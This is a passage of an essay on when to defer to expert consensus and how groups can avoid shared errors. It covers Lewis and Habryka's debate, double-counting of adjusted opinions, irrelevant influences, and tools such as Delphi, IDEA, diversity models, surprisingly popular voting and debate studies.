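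Modest and immodest people disagree partly about which skills make someone an expert. Lewis debated this with Oliver Habryka, who designs online discussion platforms, at a conference in San Francisco in 2018. Habryka agreed with much of Lewis's theory but thought people who tried to follow it would often defer to the wrong experts.

Habryka thinks that a few general skills, such as making rough numerical estimates and separating correlation from causation, matter more than knowledge of a particular field. He imagines a traditional builder who has put up many buildings by trial and error and a modern physicist who has watched only one being built, and he would trust the physicist with the next building. Similarly, a friend whose methods he knows and respects might change his mind about foreign policy more than a professor whose methods he cannot see.

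Habryka also brought up the dispute over whether Iraq had chemical weapons. Lewis replied that if a stranger had searched the internet for two hours and announced that Iraq had none, an onlooker should hardly have changed her mind, because thousands of people had studied the question for longer. The onlooker's own two-hour search would deserve no more weight. Habryka would have given a stranger who contradicted the CIA a 20 or 30 per cent chance of being right, since he knew of no experts with a good record on such questions. The stranger would have been right, but an example chosen with hindsight cannot show how often such strangers are right.

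The forecasting evidence partly supports both Lewis and Habryka. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, so general skill evidently matters a great deal. But the superforecasters had earned their title through hundreds of scored predictions. Lewis asked how carefully Habryka had checked the records of the people he trusted, and Habryka replied mainly that history shows some ways of reasoning to be far better than others. That may be true, but it doesn't show which of his friends reason in those better ways.

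When an audience member asked about experts with bad incentives, Lewis said that a bias counts in the critic's favour only if it is "selectively toxic", meaning that it harms the experts' judgement more than her own. Habryka preferred to start with how experts form their opinions, rather than with their biases, and then ask which questions they can answer reliably that way. A surgeon's experience, for example, may be a good guide to how patients fare after an operation but a poor guide to how they would have fared without it. Knowing this is more useful to a patient than a general verdict on surgeons, because it helps the patient decide when to defer.

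### Counting the same opinion twice

Modesty creates a problem of its own when people report opinions they have already adjusted to the group, because their reports then feed the group's view back to it. Lewis illustrates this by adding a third person to the example of the tree.

Adam's own impression is 0.8, while Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 0.4. The average is 0.53. But suppose Beatrice talks to Adam first, adjusts her view to 0.6 and reports only that, while Adam sticks to 0.8. Charlie now averages Adam's 0.8, Beatrice's 0.6 and his own 0.4, and gets

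(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6

Half of Beatrice's figure came from Adam, so Charlie has counted Adam's impression one and a half times and Beatrice's only half a time. Two of the three have the impression that the tree is probably not an oak, but all three now say that it probably is.

Adding more people does not correct the mistake. If others join one at a time, and each averages their own impression of 0.4 with all the earlier reports, they will all report 0.6 too.

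| People | Average of their own impressions | What the latest person reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Adam's impression makes up half of everyone else's report, however many people join. An outsider who consulted the group of twelve would find eleven people reporting 0.6, although 0.6 was nobody's own impression.

Lewis's remedy is to report two figures separately. Charlie can say, "My own impression is 0.4, but taking everyone's view into account I believe 0.53." Others should average only the first figure, and if everyone reports it, the twelfth person will correctly arrive at 0.43. This works best if people form their impressions before they hear anyone else's. A modest person therefore helps the group more by reporting her own impression than by repeating the average, even though that is usually considered more polite.

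### What deference costs the group

Deference can also stop people from forming impressions at all. Suppose 100 people could each investigate a question, and each estimate would typically miss by 30 units, with independent errors and no shared bias. If they all investigate and pool their results, the average typically misses by 3. Someone who skips the work and adopts the average of the other 99 will typically miss by 3.02, so she saves weeks of effort and loses almost no accuracy. But everyone else can reason the same way. If 96 people do, the average of the remaining four typically misses by 15, and if those four also stop, nobody has any findings to adopt.

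Lewis recognises this danger but thinks the two figures largely remove it. A researcher can spend years on a theory she thinks is probably wrong, because the field benefits if many people each explore a different unlikely idea. Sumner says he works this way, looking for the truth like a worker ant, without regard to the consensus, but that if he were dictator he would carry out the policy most economists favour.

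Perhaps few people are capable of such detachment. Habryka thinks that good mathematicians learn by arguing with what they read. A student who objects that a strange axiom cannot be true will probably understand it better than one who accepts it because mathematicians do. Lewis concedes that people who make discoveries may need to be overconfident. If so, a field could benefit from some members who overrate their own ideas, provided that outsiders rely on calmer people to summarize the evidence.

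### Believing something because of where one studied

Chance may shape people's opinions whether they dissent or conform. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where he came to accept the distinction between statements that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth also depends on the world. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He had good arguments for his view, but he suspected he would have found the opposite arguments convincing if he had gone to Harvard. Philosophers call this kind of cause an irrelevant influence, because where Cohen studied has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.

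In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White doubts that the causal story adds much. He thinks Cohen should be troubled that equally able people who know the same arguments disagree with him, and just as troubled if he had no idea why. But the story can still help show how far Cohen should trust his side. Suppose that chance decides who goes to which university, and that nearly all students adopt the local view whether or not it is true. Half of them will be right if the universities are the same size, and the number of Oxford graduates who agree with Cohen is no evidence that he is right.

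Cohen might reply that he was lucky to go to Oxford, which taught him to recognise good arguments. Adam Elga examines this kind of reply in an unpublished paper, *Lucky to Be Rational*. A Harvard graduate could say the same about Harvard, so Cohen would need a reason, independent of the disputed arguments, to think Oxford is the better guide.

A chemistry student would probably have believed in alchemy if she had been born in 1400, and her date of birth has no bearing on how metals behave. But she has good evidence that modern chemistry is more accurate than alchemy, because modern chemists make medicines and batteries that work. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), Katia Vavova argues that people should lose confidence only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She rejects the stricter demand that they first prove their own reliability, because someone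 who had to set aside all of her beliefs would have none left to use as evidence.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about dreams. Most people who are dreaming believe they are awake, but someone who is awake need not conclude that she may well be asleep, because she has evidence that a dreamer lacks. Likewise, a dissenter can answer the charge that every crank feels certain if she can point to something that cranks lack.

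Robin Hanson, an economist who defends modesty, applies the same kind of reasoning to the opinions people hold before they see any evidence. His argument, mentioned on LessWrong, is based on "pre-priors", beliefs about where those starting opinions came from. If two sisters learn that one is more optimistic only because of a gene she happened to inherit, neither can keep treating her own outlook as better informed.

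### Tests for a dissenter

A dissenter who wants to establish the third premise should be able to name the distortion she blames. "Physicists are biased" is too vague to test. Birge's suggestion that physicists stop looking for errors once they get close to the accepted speed of light was much better, because it implies that their results should agree suspiciously well, as they did.

She also needs evidence that the distortion affects the experts more than it affects her. The British radar engineers could have provided some, because stopping early at a convenient figure would have caused consistent errors in their measurements of an aircraft's position. Another physicist with a rotating mirror could not have provided it, however strongly he disagreed with his colleagues, because he would have been as tempted to stop early as they were.

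A track record is better evidence than either argument if it includes the failures. If 32 people each dissent on five questions, with an even chance of being right each time, on average one of them will be right all five times and may seem to have a gift. A dissenter should therefore write down every disagreement before she knows the outcome. *ingroup deference* raises an objection that applies even to a genuine record: "Others can see the track record as well as you." Often they have not looked at it, but if they have and are less impressed, she needs a reason to think they are underrating it.

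Finally, she should make a prediction that could fail and on which she and the experts clearly differ. Suppose an outsider puts the odds in favour of her theory at 1 to 9. She gives some event an 80 per cent chance and the experts give it 20. If it happens, the odds rise fourfold, to 4 to 9, and a second, independent success of the same kind would raise them to 16 to 9. Two failures would lower them to 1 to 144. The prediction must also be precise. A defender of Yudkowsky could say that Japan's inflation stayed low because the central bank still created too little money. That may be right, but it would count for more if Yudkowsky had said in 2013 how much would be enough.

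In some disputes, no event that could test the two sides' predictions will happen for decades. For these cases, Lewis passes on Pablo Stafforini's suggestion that the dissenter and a sceptic bet on whether an expert they hire will change his mind after reading the dissenter's argument. If he moves substantially towards her view, the sceptic pays his fee. Otherwise, the dissenter pays it. An expert who shares the field's bias may reject a good argument, so losing one such bet does not refute her. But a dissenter who expects every competent reader to reject her argument has to explain why she alone can see that it is sound.

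## Ways to make a group's errors less alike

The right remedy for shared errors depends on their cause. Having members give their estimates in secret stops them from copying one another, but it doesn't correct errors caused by a misleading report they have all read. In the table, "dependence" means that members rely on one another or on the same information.

| Remedy | Noise | Dependence | Bias that everyone shares |
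|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging private estimates | Reduces it | Prevents copying | Leaves it in place |
| Discussion between two private estimates | Reduces it | Allows some after the first estimate | Helps if a member has the missing evidence |
| Encouraging dissent | Little effect | Weakens pressure to agree | Helps if somebody doubts the shared assumption |
| Members with different methods | Reduces it | Removes some common causes | Can introduce an opposite bias |
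| A test that opponents design together | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if the opponents do not share it |
| Asking people to predict others' answers | Little effect | Corrects for shared information | Helps if some members know better |
| Making pooled probabilities more extreme | Little effect | Ignores it | Leaves it in place |
| Questions with known answers | Measure it | Measure it | Measure it |

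### Private estimates before discussion

The simplest protection against copying is for everyone to write down an estimate before anyone speaks. Even one person can benefit from estimating twice. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, in Sutherland's handbook *Transforming Conservation* (2022), describe an experiment in which people considered why their first estimate might be wrong and then made another. Averaging the two improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, while averaging with another person's estimate improved it by 7. A person's second estimate usually has much the same bias as the first, so averaging the two mainly reduces noise.

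In the Delphi technique, which dates from the 1940s, participants answer anonymously and explain their answers in writing. A facilitator sends everyone the collected answers and explanations, and they answer again. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the final answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior member to sway the others, and the explanations can bring out evidence that only one person has.

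Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong tested Delphi and several alternatives with 227 people. According to Sutherland, Delphi's average error was 3.6 points smaller than that of the participants' combined first estimates. Two other structured methods did almost as well, and the differences between the three could easily be due to chance.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a stricter version for quantities and probabilities:

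1. An organiser recruits about 8 to 12 people with varied backgrounds.
2. Each person studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range.
3. A facilitator adjusts the ranges to the same level of confidence and shows everyone the anonymous answers.
4. The group discusses the evidence, and the facilitator asks for reasons why the estimates might be wrong.
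5. Everyone privately gives a final estimate, and the facilitator averages them.

Facilitators tell IDEA groups that they do not have to agree, whereas a traditional Delphi process aims for consensus. In both methods, participants have seen one another's answers by the last round, so the first round is a better guide to how far they agreed independently.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who estimated 14 quantities that scientists would later measure on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 2018). Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also improved.

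Averaging private estimates before the discussion produced about 70 per cent of the total gain. On a score where lower is better, the median individual began at 0.042 and the median group average at about 0.031. After the discussion, the median group average was 0.027. The discussion may not have caused all of this further improvement, because no comparison group revised its estimates without one.

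Larger groups would not have helped much. When Hemming and colleagues combined the estimates of all 58 people, the result was no better than that of an average group of about seven. If the errors had been independent, the combined estimate's error should have been roughly a third of the smaller group's. Most of the error that remained after averaging was probably shared.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

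Private estimates help people who have doubts but would not voice them first. If nobody seems to have doubts, a group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan everyone favours. In a meta-analysis of five studies, Charles Schwenk found that using a devil's advocate led to slightly to moderately better decisions than following an expert's recommendation.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her experiment, in which participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low amount. A third person, B, either agreed or argued for a high amount. Some participants believed B meant it, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases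 because the researchers had written them in advance.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their own position, whereas sincere dissent made people consider the question more broadly. In a later experiment, Nemeth's team assessed the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent did better than a devil's advocate, even when participants knew that the advocate really held the assigned view.

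Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending. Sincere dissent may also deserve to be taken more seriously because it is evidence that an able person can look at the same case and reach a different conclusion. A devil's advocate provides only arguments, since they would have disagreed whatever they thought of the case.

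These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no dissent and worse than sincere dissent. But Nemeth measured how people thought and what they proposed, which does not show how often they would have been right.

Groups can also make dissent normal without assigning it to anyone. Tom Postmes and colleagues gave groups a hidden-profile task about job candidates. Some groups had first made a poster together, which gave them practice in agreeing, while others had debated a proposed law. Before discussing the candidates, only 11 per cent of members favoured the best one. Afterwards, 67 per cent did in the groups that had debated, compared with 22 per cent in those that had made a poster.

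### Choosing members who think differently

Encouraging dissent does not help if nobody in the group doubts the assumption behind the error, so the group may need different members. Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team picked at random can do better than a team of the best individuals.

Their main evidence is a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The problem is a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points are better solutions. A problem solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. The solver (12, 4, 5) checks the point 12 steps ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then tries 4 steps, then 5, then 12 again, and stops when none of the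 three leads to a higher point. In a team, each member starts where the last one stopped, and the team finishes when no member can find a higher point.

Grim and colleagues compared the nine best individual solvers with nine random ones on 1,000 loops. The random team reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for the best team, and won 97.6 per cent of the time. The best solvers were too similar. On one loop, all nine had both 4 and 12 in their lists, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

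Hong and Page also proved that a large enough team of solvers drawn at random from a large enough pool will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the pool's best solvers. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the highest point, that wherever the search gets stuck, some solver can find a higher point, and that one solver is the best on average.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that the theorem is nearly trivial. She illustrates the proof with a die whose faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. Ten thousand throws will include more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all the same solver. They do no better than one copy, which sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every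 solver with a group of identical copies of the best one, which no employer could hire.

Thompson also found an error in Hong and Page's theorem. They had assumed only that some solver would move from any point below the top, but that solver might move to another point of the same height. The theorem needs a further condition, such as that no two points are equally high. Grim and colleagues consider the error easy to repair.

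She objects that the random teams in the simulation may have won because they were random. When she built teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random team. Grim and colleagues reply that this measure compares the order of the numbers in two lists, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same numbers. Teams chosen to cover as many different numbers as possible clearly beat random teams. Coverage, a more sensible kind of diversity, seems to explain the result.

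The more serious problem is that the "best" solvers in the simulation are hardly experts. Because the heights are random, a solver that does well on one loop is no more likely than others to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues made the loops smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights and skill carried over from one loop to another. Once the loops were smooth enough, the team of best solvers won, though only by about half a per cent. Random teams did better again when solvers could use a wider range of numbers.

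A team of the best individuals is still not always the best team. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show when. Romaniega proves a result in the opposite direction, in which a more able but less diverse group beats a fully diverse one.

The simulation also leaves out shared errors in judging solutions, which matter most here. Every solver can see the true height of a point, so a bad suggestion does no harm and the team always recognises an improvement. Experts who share a bias misjudge the heights in the same way. A diverse team of such experts would search more thoroughly, but might settle more reliably on a solution that only looks best.

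When people estimate a quantity, diversity helps for a different reason, which is that their errors can cancel. But a newcomer's inaccuracy can outweigh this benefit. For example, two experts might each have a typical error of 10, with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. If the group takes a simple average, adding a third person with uncorrelated errors helps only if that person's typical error is below about 22. Someone with a typical error of 30 would raise the group's typical error from 9.75 to 11.9, which is worse than either expert alone. If the group knew how inaccurate the newcomer was, it could give that person's estimate about a tenth of the weight and reduce the error to 9.3.

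Groups that choose their own members also tend to lose their variety. Arbuzov models a team that hires its own replacements and whose members slightly prefer candidates of their own type. In this model, a majority that arises by chance can last a long time, but giving both types equal seats on the hiring panel removes the majority's advantage.

### Opponents who design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each side. A neutral colleague often settles disputes. Each side has a reason to look for flaws that would favour the other, so the study is less likely to be biased towards either.

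A well-known example concerns money and happiness. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. In 2023 Kahneman and Killingsworth published a joint reanalysis of Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Happiness rose with income for most people, but levelled off at about $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth. The 2010 study's questions identified unhappy people well but distinguished poorly between degrees of happiness, so the study had mostly picked up the levelling off among the unhappiest.

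With Killingsworth's data alone, each side might have kept defending its own average. The collaboration worked because the two sides disagreed about something they could test with the data. But the collaboration could not have exposed an assumption they shared, such as that people can accurately report how happy they are.

### Using people's predictions of one another

A group may vote for the wrong answer even when some of its members know the right one. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, since people on both sides were about equally sure.

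Prelec and colleagues ask each person to predict how others will vote, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. People who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know it is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong.

The method works in theory even if both sides reason perfectly. Suppose 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent say yes because it is not. Everyone knows these two percentages, and starts with even odds on which case is real. Each person's own hunch then counts as evidence. Someone who leans towards yes now thinks there is a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent, chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and expects a yes vote of

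0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

Someone who leans towards no puts the chance at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20 per cent, and by the same calculation expects 66 per cent to vote yes.

| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes vote | 60% | 90% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 73% | 77% |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes |
| More popular than predicted | No | Yes |

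The majority says yes in both cases, but the surprisingly popular answer is right both times. People's predictions of the vote always fall between the two possible results, so the true answer gets more votes than they expect.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, surprisingly popular voting made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to ranking several options.

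The art prices show how a group can count shared knowledge too often. Professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so a cautious one who sees an unfamiliar painting will usually guess less. For a $100,000 work, an average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each vote already reflected the rarity of expensive works, and the majority vote in effect counted that rarity again for every voter. The surprisingly popular method needed only about a quarter of the votes to call a work expensive.

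Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed a similar correction for numerical estimates in 2019. Suppose an ox weighs 1,200 pounds, and everyone has read a notice that estimates its weight at 1,300. People's private impressions vary but average 1,200. If each person guesses halfway between the notice and their own impression, the mean guess is 1,250, however many people guess.

Now ask them to predict the average guess. Each person knows that the others have read the notice, but has to guess their private impressions, and the best guess is the person's own final estimate. The average prediction is therefore halfway between 1,300 and 1,250, or 1,275. Predictions lean further towards the shared information than the guesses do, so moving away from the predictions gives a better answer:

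corrected estimate = mean guess + (mean guess − mean prediction) = 1,250 − 25 = 1,225

This simple version removes half the error. Somebody who knew that people had given the notice half the weight could double the correction and get 1,200. But if everyone had just copied the notice, the guesses and the predictions would both be 1,300, so the method would make no correction.

### Pushing probabilities away from 50 per cent

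If several people have different evidence for the same conclusion, the average of their probabilities is too cautious. Suppose three forecasters start at even odds, and each has independent evidence that raises the probability of an event to 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and get 343 to 27, a probability of 93 per cent. Analysts therefore often "extremise" a pooled probability by raising its odds to a power, in this case 3. Sutherland reports that extremised forecasts have performed well.

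But if the three forecasters have all read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence, and the right answer is still 70 per cent. The table shows the expected Brier score (lower is better), assuming each forecaster has interpreted the evidence correctly.

| | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent pieces of evidence | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| One shared piece of evidence | 0.21 | 0.26 |

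With shared evidence, extremising does worse than always saying 50 per cent, which scores 0.25. The three forecasts are the same in both rows, so an analyst cannot tell from them which power to use. The analyst can work out which power did best on past questions, but that power may be too high for a new question on which everyone relies on one source.

### What argument adds

A vote or an average uses only people's conclusions. Argument also lets people examine one another's reasons, so someone who can demonstrate the right answer can change the majority's mind. In a reasoning puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to work out which cards one must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

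Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could break it. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 75 per cent of groups found the answer, compared with 9 per cent of students who worked alone. A majority vote among those students would almost always have been wrong.

People often cannot prove their answers to factual questions, so others have to judge how much to trust them. Sutherland cites a study of 211 teams in which discussion made groups more accurate only if the more accurate members were also more confident beforehand. If the most confident member is wrong, discussion can spread the error.

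Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether hearing both sides helps people overcome a false belief. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Participants then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again.

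With a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among participants who consulted a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A debate always includes a case against what the reader already believes, whereas a single adviser may reinforce a mistake.

The gain is less impressive than it looks, because participants who read the debates started below the 50 per cent accuracy expected from guessing. If the debates had only made them unsure enough to guess, their accuracy would still have risen by nearly nine points. The percentages imply about 92 participants, too few to show that 57.6 per cent is better than guessing.

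Combining readers' answers by majority vote gave stronger results. Accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it, and from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the votes were weighted by confidence. When people discussed a debate in small groups after reading it, accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63 per cent. The debate had probably given them all the same arguments, leaving little new to share.

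Carro and colleagues also used panels of seven AI models as judges, and here variety made a difference. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent when the judges were drawn from several models. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy went from 51 to 48 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance.

### What no calculation can detect

Guesses alone cannot reveal a bias that everyone shares, such as the one caused by the misleading notice beside the ox, even if people also report their confidence or predictions. Suppose one ox weighs 1,200 pounds and the visitors have no shared bias, while another weighs 1,100 pounds and everyone guesses 100 pounds too high. Both groups could give the same set of answers, so any rule that uses only those answers will be wrong about at least one ox.

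This argument also applies to the surprisingly popular method. It can find the capital of Pennsylvania because some people have heard of Harrisburg. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be false.

To detect a bias that all its members share, a group needs something outside its own opinions, such as a measurement. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the organisers ask experts questions whose answers only the organisers know. They then give the experts who do well more weight on the questions that matter. According to Sutherland, this method beat equal weighting in 74 per cent of 73 applications. The test questions can also reveal a shared bias, which the organisers can then subtract from the panel's next estimate.

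The correction works only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. For example, superforecasters' record on short-term political questions did not indicate that most of them would underestimate AI progress.
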